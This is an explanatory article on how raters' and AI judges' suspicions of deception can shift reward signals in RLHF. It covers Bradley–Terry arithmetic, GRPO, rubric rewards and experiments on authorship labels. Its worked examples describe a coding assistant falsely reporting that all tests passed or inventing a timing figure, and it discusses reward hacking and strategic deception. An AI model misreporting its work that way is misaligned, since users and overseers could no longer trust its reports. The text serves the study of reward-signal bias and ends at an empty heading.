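# How raters' and AI judges' expectations of deception can enter the reward signals that train language models

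## How do human and AI judgments become a training signal?

Preference training adjusts a language model according to judgments about its outputs. A language model first learns to continue text, which does not guarantee that it will continue a question with a good answer. Developers therefore ask people, and increasingly other language models, which of several answers is better, and then train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

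A rater is a person who scores or compares outputs for training, and an AI judge is a language model that does the same job. Either can start the task already expecting deception. A rater who has read a lot about chatbots that lie, or an AI judge whose instructions warn that the model under review may be lying, could interpret an unclear answer as deceptive, and the resulting score would be used in training like any other.

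### From a choice to a number

Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers and learns the format of a conversation. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, the textbook author Lambert describes the next steps, in which developers collect comparisons of answers, train a second model on them, and use the second model's scores to change the first.

For example, a user might ask a coding assistant to fix a bug and then run the program's 200 tests. When the work is over, the model writes two versions of its closing message. In answer A, it reports that it ran the tests and that all 200 passed. In answer B, it describes the same fix, makes no claim about the tests, and suggests that the user run them. The rater also sees a log of the session, which breaks off after test 140.

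The rater picks one of two answers. Some interfaces offer five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early RLHF work used eight grades and no tie. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers mostly reduce the grade to a record of which answer won and which lost, and these records are the preference data used for training. The winner is labeled "chosen", which means only that it was judged better than the other answer; both may be wrong. The record also omits the reason for the choice, so a rater who picked B because A looked like a lie leaves the same record as one who picked B because it was shorter. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert similarly complains that the final reward is a single number combining helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's psychology and culture and any influence from the interface.

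The second model is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Most developers fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had chatbots to compare:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. In the derivation in Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded pair adds a penalty of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is small when the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did and grows the more it disagrees.

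Suppose 100 raters compare the two closing messages and 73 of them choose A. The best fit makes A's reward 1 higher than B's, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The rewards could be 1.5 and 0.5, 101.5 and 100.5, or −3 and −4.

Because only the gap between the two scores affects the predicted choice, distrust changes the training signal only if it lowers raters' opinion of one answer more than the other. Suppose the same 100 raters come to distrust the model. If they think somewhat less of both answers and 73 still choose A, the data and the reward model stay the same. But if they mainly distrust A, because it makes a claim that the log doesn't support, perhaps only 27 choose it. The gap becomes −1, and training treats B as the better answer. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs of the model they are training, or of a close relative, so both answers in a pair often come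 from the same source, and a blanket low opinion of that source cancels out.

*Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models, gives a short general proof that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards. The penalty and the ranking therefore stay the same too. The proof doesn't extend to reward models that developers fit directly to ratings, such as marks out of five, because there the penalty depends on how far the reward is from the mark. If raters mark down every answer on some topic, they will lower the reward for that whole topic.

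In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes answers to many prompts and the reward model scores each one. Training raises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model can end up producing odd text that scores well. The number that training raises is the reward signal.

Many recent systems turn rewards into a training signal with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards around the group's average. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1. Subtracting 5 points from all four does not change where each stands relative to the average. Subtracting 3 points from only the first answer lowers the average to 0.25 and puts that answer below it. Training then makes the first answer rarer and the two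 middle answers more common, even though their scores have not changed.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, explain that GRPO cancels a shift in reward that all the answers to a prompt share, but not a preference among those answers. They studied demographic wording in prompts, not honesty. In their example, the reward model prefers warmly worded answers for one group and plain lists for another, and GRPO will teach the language model to answer the two groups differently. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who doubts one kind of answer more than another.

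Whether a shift shared by all the rewards for a prompt cancels out depends on the algorithm. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the updates of PPO, a widely used older algorithm. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and subtracting a good prediction removes most of the shift.

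### When the judge is a language model

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and the price of a language model's judgment at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data are less noisy but more biased. Human data do have well-known biases, such as toward long answers and flattery. The difference could matter for expectations about honesty, because many raters' opinions of chatbots partly cancel out unless they lean the same way, while a single AI judge brings the same leaning to every comparison.

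An AI judge works from written instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote about ten short principles in plain language, which they called a "constitution". They showed a language model two answers to a harmful request and asked which was better according to one of the principles. The model's choices became preference data on harmlessness, which they mixed with human choices on helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on the mixed data and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Lambert gives "Is the answer truthful?" as an example of a principle that this kind of method can use. A judge with that instruction has to decide whether answer A is true from the same broken-off log that anyone else would see.

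A rubric is a checklist for judging answers to a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labeled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. An AI judge then scores an answer against the list, and that score is the reward, with no comparison between two answers and no separate reward model. Some rubric items leave little to opinion. For example, one rubric that Lambert reprints, for a museum curator who wants ideas for an exhibit, requires exactly five artifacts, and a judge's view of the model's honesty won't change the count. Another item on the same list is whether the response communicates information accurately, and a judge's expectations of deception could affect that score.

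When a judge's score is used as the reward, the judge's errors enter training directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the score as the true quality of the answer, plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus noise. The noise averages out over many answers, but the bias doesn't. The paper is concerned with biases such as a preference for long or self-praising answers. Unfounded suspicion triggered by some feature of an answer would also be part of the bias term, lowering the score.

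There is some evidence that the choice of judge affects the trained model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different AI judges, and found that changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in scores. They compared judges in general and did not examine how much each one trusted the model, so the result shows only that a judge's habits, whatever they are, can affect the model it trains.

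A human rater usually just clicks, while an AI judge often writes a long explanation before its verdict. If developers keep only the score, a remark like "this claim looks fabricated" can affect the model only through that score. Some methods also use the text. In an earlier stage of Constitutional AI, the model criticizes its own answer to a harmful request and then rewrites the answer. In one example, the model first helps someone break into a neighbor's wifi, then notes that this is an invasion of privacy, then writes a refusal. Bai and colleagues trained on the request and the final rewrite, but not on the criticism. A criticism that wrongly accused the model of lying would therefore not itself become training text, but a rewrite that accepted the accusation would.

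Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used a judge's written feedback to train its model Composer 2.5. In Lambert's simplified account, a judge with a list of common bugs reads the model's work and inserts a hint into the text wherever it finds a bug. Training then moves the model toward what it would have written if it had seen the hint. The judge's feedback shapes the model word by word and carries much more information than a single score.

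*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 models, describes dropping the usual reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained scores its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answering. Whatever it learns about judging answers therefore ends up in the same weights it uses to write them.

### Deception, honest error and the incomplete log

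Answer A reports 200 passing tests, but the log beside it stops at 140. There are at least three possible explanations. All the tests may have run and passed, and the program that saves the log may have cut off its output, as such programs often do with long text. In that case the message is true. Alternatively, the run may have crashed after test 140, and the model may have mistaken an unbroken column of passes for a complete run. That would be an honest error, meaning a false statement that the speaker believes is true. Or the run may have crashed, and the model may have reported success even though it could see the crash message.

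Deception here means an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker takes to be false. It depends on the speaker's beliefs and intent rather than on whether the statement is true. A model that reports running tests it never started is deceiving the user about having run them, even if every test would have passed. It is harder to establish what a language model "takes to be false" than what a person does, and the phrase may not apply to models at all. In a case like this one, the usable evidence is the information available to the model when it wrote the message.

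The rater doesn't have that evidence. The wording of answer A is the same in all three histories, and so is the log. An output is ambiguous if, given what the judge can see, it fits both an honest and a deceptive explanation. Seeing the full log would remove most of the rater's doubt. Without it, the rater may rely on a prior opinion of how often models like this one lie. Here, a suspicious judge is one whose prior opinion gives deception a substantial probability, whether or not that opinion is well founded.

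A belief about the model's honesty may change the score that a rater or AI judge gives an ambiguous output, but the changed score won't necessarily change the model. A suspicion that lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount mostly cancels out before it reaches the model. If it lowers the score of answer A, which reports that all 200 tests passed, but not the score of answer B, training discourages messages like A, even in sessions where the tests did pass.

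## How can a prior belief about honesty change the score of an ambiguous answer?

The arithmetic below shows when suspicion lowers one answer's score more than the other's, and how large the effect could be. The rater is hypothetical, the formula is a guess at how a suspicious person might score answers, and the numbers are made up.

### A rater who takes off points for suspected lying

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a web page loads slowly. In answer A, the assistant says that a slow database query is the most likely cause and explains how to check. In answer B, it says that it timed the page, that one query takes 1.9 seconds, and that adding an index will fix it. The rater sees both answers but no log of the assistant's work. Answer B is more useful if it is true, but the model could have made up the timing.

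The rater gives each answer y a score:

s(y) = q(y) − λ · P(deceptive | y)

Here q(y) is the quality of the answer, leaving honesty aside. P(deceptive | y) is how likely the rater thinks deception is after reading the answer, and λ is the number of points the rater would take off if certain of it. The rater gets the probability from Bayes' rule, starting from the prior p:

P(deceptive | y) = p·L / (p·L + 1 − p)

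The likelihood ratio L is the share of deceptive answers that have the features the rater sees, divided by the share of honest answers that have them. If L = 1, the features are equally common in both, and reading the answer doesn't change the rater's prior. If L = 3, they are three times as common in deceptive answers, which makes the rater more suspicious but doesn't prove that the answer is deceptive.

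Suppose answer B is half a point better than answer A, but B's exact timing is three times as likely if the answer is deceptive as if it is honest (L = 3), while A's evidence is neutral (L = 1). Suppose also that the rater subtracts λ = 4 points times the probability of deception. At a prior of 0.3, that probability stays at 0.3 for A and rises to 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, for B. B therefore loses 1.05 points more than A, which turns its lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.55. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater then picks B about 37% of the time.

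| Prior p | Probability that A is deceptive | Probability that B is deceptive | Extra points B loses | Chance that the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 59% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 56% |

A rater who is almost sure that the model is lying picks B nearly as often as one who trusts it. At a prior of 0.9, both answers already look like lies, so B's timing adds little suspicion. The two penalties are large but almost equal, and mostly cancel. If A also contained an unsupported timing with L = 3, the penalties would be equal and the rater would pick B 62% of the time at any prior.

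General suspicion therefore affects the comparison only when one answer has features that make it look more deceptive than the other. The extra penalty on B is λ·p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1)), which is zero when p is 0 or 1, or when L is 1. The penalty is largest at p = 1/(1 + √L). For L = 3, that is a prior of about 0.37, where the rater picks B 36% of the time. In this example, B loses the majority at any prior between about 0.08 and 0.80. Features that look more suspicious raise the peak penalty and move it to a lower prior. At L = 10, the peak is at a prior of about 0.24, and the extra penalty there is nearly double the peak at L = 3.

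The penalties would not cancel if the rater marked each answer separately. At a prior of 0.9, A would lose 3.6 points and B nearly 3.9. Real raters may also not follow the formula. Someone who thinks every answer is a lie might stop reading carefully and click at random.

### When the rater can guess the source

So far the rater has had the same prior for both answers, but some comparisons mix models, and a rater may recognize a familiar style or see a source label. Suppose the rater thinks B comes from a model with a reputation for lying and gives it a prior of 0.3, while A gets 0.02. If neither text has any suspicious feature, L = 1 for both. B then loses 1.12 points more than A, and the rater picks B about 35% of the time.

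When only the prior for B rises, the effect keeps growing instead of peaking in the middle. If the prior for B is 0.9 and the prior for A stays at 0.02, the rater picks B only about 5% of the time, compared with 56% when both priors are 0.9. The effect also adds to that of ambiguous features. With priors of 0.3 for B and 0.02 for A, and the original L = 3 for B's timing, the rater picks B about 16% of the time. The arithmetic is the same even if the rater's guess about the source is wrong.

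### Reasonable suspicion and three faults

A rater who marks B down may be reasoning correctly. If models deceived in 30% of such cases, picking B 37% of the time would be a correct use of Bayes' rule, given how much this rater dislikes being lied to. In *Interpretations and methods*, a paper on how social psychologists misread their own data, Jussim, Crawford and colleagues (2016) accept that confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, is sometimes defensible on Bayesian grounds, but they doubt that most cases are. It can be defensible, for example, when people explain why they hold one conclusion to a higher standard than another. Jussim and colleagues rarely see researchers do that, and a rater who only clicks on an answer doesn't have to give a reason.

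The rater can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. One is to start from a wrong prior. If the true rate of deception is 2%, about 94% of answers like B are honest, but a rater who assumes a rate of 30% will reject most of them. The right prior is hard to work out.

Raters can also overestimate the strength of the evidence. A rater may correctly believe that deception is rare, at 2%, but see exact figures as a classic sign of lying and treat L as 20 when it is really 3. That rater picks B about 36% of the time.

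Raters can also count the prior twice. Suppose that 0.3 is the right prior. Because the rater already expects a lie when reading answer B, the timing looks more suspicious than it otherwise would, as if L were 6. The rater then combines this impression with the prior as though it were independent evidence. The probability of deception comes out at 0.72 instead of 0.56, and the rater picks B about 24% of the time. Unlike a rater who exaggerates evidence whatever they expect, this rater would read the timing correctly if they didn't expect a lie.

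These faults are hard to tell apart in preference data, which record only that B lost. An experimenter can learn more by giving people different expectations, showing them all the same evidence, and asking both what they saw and what they concluded.

### Hannah's test and the man in the video

In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, a study of social class and perceived ability rather than honesty, Darley and Gross (1983) asked 70 Princeton undergraduates to judge the academic ability of a nine-year-old fourth grader called Hannah. Some students saw a video of Hannah in a run-down urban neighborhood and read that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a suburb and read that her parents were an attorney and a freelance writer. Half of each group rated her straight away. The other half first watched a 12-minute tape of her answering 25 test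 questions, in which she got some easy ones wrong and some hard ones right. Ten more students saw only the test, and on average they placed her near her own grade.

Students who saw only Hannah's neighborhood, whether urban or suburban, rated her close to her actual grade. Students who also watched her take the test saw the same tape in both cases, but they rated the suburban Hannah well above her grade and the urban Hannah below it. By Bayes' rule, evidence that fits two views equally well should leave people as far apart as they were before, but the students who watched the tape were further apart than those who hadn't.

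Students who expected a good performance also thought the questions were harder, rating them at a grade level of 4.8, against 3.9 in the other group. They estimated that Hannah had got 94% of the easy questions right, against 79%, and 69% of the moderate ones, against 53%. The estimates for the difficult questions were almost the same, at 37% and 36%. One student wrote that the urban Hannah had "difficulty accepting new information", while the suburban Hannah had the "ability to apply what she knows to unfamiliar problems".

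This looks a lot like counting the prior twice. It is sensible to fill a gap in memory with a guess based on what one expected, but a mistake to then treat the guess as something the tape showed. Both groups cited the test as support for their opposite conclusions, and both rated family background as slightly less than useful for judging ability.

Darley and Gross discuss two objections. The first is that social class does correlate with school results, so the students may have been using valid information. Darley and Gross reply that a group's average doesn't settle one child's ability, and that by "bias" they mean the process of judging, whether or not the final rating is accurate. The second objection is that students who saw no test had the same opinions as those who did, but kept quiet about them. The forms were anonymous, but Darley and Gross concede that some students may have held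 back because they felt watched. If so, the test may not have widened the disagreement, although the two groups who saw it still described it differently.

Another possible weakness is that the experimenter put on the tape and so could have known which version each student saw. Jussim and colleagues found that this problem is hard to rule out in social psychology. Of the 63 experiments they examined in which an experimenter met the participants, only 15 were reported as having an experimenter who didn't know each participant's condition.

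Later attempts to repeat the result seem to have failed. A 2015 article by Claire Lehmann, quoted on Econlib, reports that two exact replications found the opposite pattern, in which people used the stereotype when they knew nothing else about a person and dropped it when they knew more. This is a secondhand account for general readers, and it is unclear how exact the replications were. But it fits the wider record described in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (Jussim, 2015), which reports several failures to replicate classic expectation studies and concludes that biases in how people see each other are real but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting".

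Even so, both sides expect a prior to matter when the evidence is unclear. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, argues that people apply stereotypes roughly rationally, and says that stereotypes often influence judgments when information about the individual is missing or ambiguous. Answer B's timing is ambiguous in this way. A weak effect could still matter in training if most raters lean the same way.

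In an earlier study, the effect of a label depended on who was judging. Langer and Abelson (1974) showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a new job. They told half that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient. Behavior therapists, who focus on what people do, described him as fairly well adjusted under either label. Psychoanalytically trained clinicians, who look for hidden conflicts, described him as significantly more disturbed when told he was a patient.

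*Reparative therapy and confirmation bias* (2012), a blog post on clinical judgment, reprints some of the descriptions. Analysts who thought the man was a job applicant called him "candid and innovative" and "ordinary, straightforward". Those who thought he was a patient described him as a "tight, defensive person" who was "frightened of his own aggressive impulses".

The word "patient" was evidence, even though it was false in this case, because people in treatment are more likely to be troubled than people looking for work. That could justify a somewhat lower rating from the analysts. It is harder to see how it justifies their finding particular impulses in the man that the other analysts, watching the same tape, didn't mention. The behavior therapists may also have made the opposite mistake and ignored a useful clue.

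Spending more time with a person may not correct an earlier expectation about them. Langer and Abelson cite a 1970 study in which Huguenard, Sager and Ferguson led interviewers in simulated job interviews to expect a warm or a cold person. The expectation affected the interviewers' ratings, but the length of the interview (10, 20 or 30 minutes) did not.

A newer study, reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter*, comes a little closer to testing beliefs about honesty. Physicians-in-training read one of two chart notes about the same hypothetical patient. The neutral note said his home pain medication had not relieved the pain. The other said the pain had not been helped by "any of the narcotic medications he says he has already taken", which hints that he might not have taken them. Readers of the second note formed more negative opinions of the patient and treated his pain less aggressively,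 even when they noticed that the language was stigmatizing. That note was also unkind in other ways, including a remark about his girlfriend's shoes on the bed, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the hint of dishonesty. Experiments that tell people and AI judges to expect dishonesty test the effect of that expectation more directly.

### Why the answer alone rarely settles intent

Reading answer B more closely would not help the rater much, because it is hard to tell whether a language model meant to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem and focuses mainly on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Developers can test a deception detector only on examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues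 argue that such examples don't yet exist in the form that matters most.

Suppose the assistant never timed the page and invented the figure of 1.9 seconds. There are several possible explanations besides an attempt to mislead the user. For example, the model may have learned in training that answers with exact figures score well and now produces them by habit. Smith and colleagues compare this sort of behavior to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously skeptical. Researchers can similarly change a language model's prompt and see how its answers change, but a rater usually has only one answer to go on.

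The model may also be playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario was real. When they told it that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. Similarly, an assistant asked about a slow page might think it was being asked to write an example diagnosis.

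Or the model may believe the false statement. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the instructions probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was wrong but honest. A made-up timing earlier in a conversation could work the same way if the model later repeats it as fact.

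These explanations are hard to separate because we usually judge intent by using two of an agent's goals, beliefs and actions to infer the third. If we know what an animal wants and what it does, for example, we can often infer what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and that in a plain conversation its only actions are more text.

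Better evidence sometimes exists. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Smith and colleagues consider the label generally unambiguous if that reasoning includes an explicit plan to mislead the user. The absence of such a plan doesn't prove honesty, because written reasoning isn't always faithful. A complete log of the assistant's work could also show that it never timed the page, but showing that it meant to deceive takes more evidence.

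This lack of reliable examples also affects the rater's L. To know that exact timings are three times as common in deceptive answers as in honest ones, someone would need a collection of answers already sorted into the two groups. Without one, raters have to guess how suspicious an exact timing is, and a rater who marks down an honest answer usually won't find out that it was honest.

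## Do people and AI judges score the same text differently when told who wrote it?

An experimenter can measure how a belief affects a score by changing the belief and keeping the text the same, so that the text can't explain any change in the score. The easiest belief to change is the one about authorship, because it takes only a source label, a line beside the text such as "AI-generated" or "written by a human".

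The experiments below are about authorship, and believing that a machine wrote an answer is different from believing that the machine is lying. They still show how far an expectation about a source can move a score, and several of them gave people and AI judges the same task.

### Health answers with true and false labels

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, paired each of 150 health questions with two answers, one by human professionals and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Experts checked that the two kinds of answer were comparable in length and format. Each answer could be labelled as written by human professionals or by AI, whether or not the label was true. Forty people, nearly all from outside medicine, read 12 answers each and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as credibility and reliability. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

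People gave answers labeled as human-written an average score of 3.80 and answers labeled as AI-written 3.67. The gap of 0.13 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice in one person's ratings. The real author made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. Even with the AI label, GPT-4o's answers scored higher (3.78) than the professionals' answers with the human label (3.67).

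Sun and colleagues also tracked where people looked. People's eyes stopped more often on the label when the text was labeled as human-written, and more often on the answer when it was labeled as AI-written. The extra attention to the answer could mean that people read more critically when they think a machine wrote the text. Critical reading could raise or lower the score of an ambiguous output, since a careful reader might find a fault or might see that the answer was sound.

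Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then did the same rating task. All eight rated the same answers higher under the human label, in most cases by a statistically significant margin, and all eight preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals'. When Sun and colleagues replaced the label with the meaningless word "TAG", scores were closer to those under the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowers scores more than the human label raises them.

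Some of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal numbers. In these models, the probabilities of the five possible ratings were more spread out under the AI label, so the score was less certain. Attention, the set of weights that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier word, was also higher per word for the label than for the answer. Sun and colleagues call these measurements correlates and don't claim that they explain the scores. Their check supports that caution, because the meaningless tag often received the most attention but produced scores like those under the human label.

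### A bus ride told thirty ways

Preference data usually come from a choice between two answers, and Haverals and Martin (2026) tested authorship labels in that format in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages, in English translation, from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage from a plain account of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

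Haverals and Martin showed people and AI judges both versions and asked them to pick the one that fit the style better. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, which put Queneau's name on GPT-4's text. The 556 people judged five styles each, and 13 models did the same task. In a second study, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 exercises and then judged one another's versions against Queneau's, which produced 17,596 judgments. The table shows how often each group picked the AI-written version.

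| Who judged | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 AI judges, texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Without labels, people and AI judges both scored the two versions about equally. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between results with correct and with swapped labels, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the 13 AI judges. All 13 showed more bias than people did, but the amount varied a lot, with Llama 4 Maverick showing the least and the old GPT-3.5 Turbo the most.

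The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into the reward gaps that a reward model trained on such choices would learn. Adding correct authorship labels lowers the AI version's reward, relative to Queneau's, by about 0.3 with people as judges and about 0.8 with AI judges. The shift with AI judges is about three-quarters of the 1.05 shift for the hypothetical rater who had a prior of 0.3 and took points off for suspected lying.

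Such a reward model would have to learn from pairs of one human-written and one machine-written text. Most training pairs contain two model outputs, so the shift in scores matters mainly where developers compare a model's answer with a human-written one or use scores for single answers.

Part of the effect might come from prestige, since one label named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other named a chatbot. Haverals and Martin retested the AI judges with plainer labels, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then with labels that favored the AI, "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The bias stayed about the same size. They didn't repeat these tests with people, so Queneau's name may still account for some of the bias in people's scores.

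One exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". The version by Queneau's translator follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. AI judges picked GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People moved the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people applied the rule when they could check it, while the AI judges excused a supposed human for breaking it. GPT-4o mini even praised GPT-4's text for avoiding "e" throughout.

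### "Your own" and "another language model"

An AI judge sometimes scores its own work, as DeepSeek's V4 models did during training. Many researchers have reported self-preference, meaning that a language model rates its own outputs above those of other models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better, and a lenient judge gives high marks to all answers, including its own. Researchers have proposed that self-preference may arise because a judge recognizes its own style or because it favors text that it finds predictable.

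In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for building a story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 sets in total. The sets still reflected the models' preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had picked a set about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

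The same ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven gave their own sets higher scores on average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets near the top. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the harshness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had given nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. Without them, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

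Dropping judges after looking at the data can bias the result, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let self-preference vary by judge. They again found no significant self-preference on average, although individual judges varied widely.

The labeled test paired each of 40 sets that a judge had chosen with another model's set that the judge had scored almost the same. The judge then rated the sets one at a time, each with a note calling it either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the note called it the judge's own. The set's true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, and false labels had as much effect as true ones.

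The 0.43 is an average over judges that behaved differently. Six scored "own" sets higher and "other" sets lower than they had without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 raised "own" sets by 0.28 and barely changed "other" sets, while GPT-5.5 left "own" sets alone and lowered "other" sets by 0.34. In a comparison between an "own" answer and another model's answer, Claude's bonus and GPT-5.5's penalty would produce nearly the same preference data, but only the penalty looks at all like distrust of an outside source.

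The "own" label can also lower a mark. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which the ten models wrote and another model put into a uniform style. On 10-point scales, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A judge that simply favored itself would have raised feasibility too. Calling an idea the judge's own may make it seem bolder and therefore harder to carry out, though Chae and colleagues didn't test this.

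### A name in the file

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) used a weaker cue, the name of the file. The four test documents were Popov's own writing and had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model exam answer in economics, and part of an unfinished book. Each had six filenames, one plain ("Document"), two with human names (Sergey and Chen), and three with chatbot names (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). Three recent models each scored the writing quality of every combination of document and filename 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 10,944 scores.

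Popov compared the scores of texts with chatbot filenames to the average for the plain filename and "Sergey". With the chatbot filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower, Gemini 4 Argon 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.12 higher. The average mixes two rather different baselines, though, so the second and third columns below use Popov's other comparisons to separate them and check whether Claude is the exception it seems to be. The last column comes from a follow-up study in which the same three judges scored 90 AI-written texts.

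| Judge | Chatbot name against no name | Chatbot name against "Sergey" | Chatbot name against human names, AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Claude appeared to favor AI labels because it gave the plain file its lowest score. Compared with that file, a chatbot's name and Sergey's name each raised the score by about a quarter of a point. None of the three judges scored text higher on average under chatbot names than under human names. In the larger follow-up, with 25,920 scores, all three scored it a little over a tenth of a point lower under chatbot names.

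These effects are small on a 10-point scale, but the judges gave only scores between 2.5 and 6.8, so a tenth of a point matters more than it would if they had used the whole scale.

Some documents' scores also shifted more than the averages show. With a chatbot's name on the file, Claude scored the teaching assignment 0.15 lower and each of the other three documents about 0.2 higher. With its own name on the file rather than a rival's, it scored the book extract 0.56 lower and the exam answer 0.75 higher. Popov estimates that the share of the label effect common to every document was about 60% for GPT and Gemini but under 20% for Claude. The follow-up gave similar figures.

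Variation in the label effect matters for training because only the constant part cancels when answers are compared. If the same note about authorship lowers one answer's score by 0.4 points and raises another's by 0.2, their order can change even though both carried the same label. Popov's documents differ far more in subject and length than answers to one prompt would, so the variation in training might be smaller. These experiments didn't measure it for answers to the same prompt.

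In the follow-up, Popov also looked for self-preference in unlabeled texts, after adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 higher than expected and GPT scored its own 0.34 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. So at least some judges can still show self-preference after these adjustments when they see a model's prose, even though the adjustments removed it for story elements. This may happen more because models in the same family share an idea of good writing than because the judge recognizes its family's texts.

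The service Popov used to access the models cut off filenames, so the names went into the prompt as text. In a small extra trial, putting Claude's own name in the prompt raised the score it gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened the document as an uploaded file, its name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The trial covered only one model and one document, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of any label effect outside the setup that produced it.

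### Where labels move people more than judges

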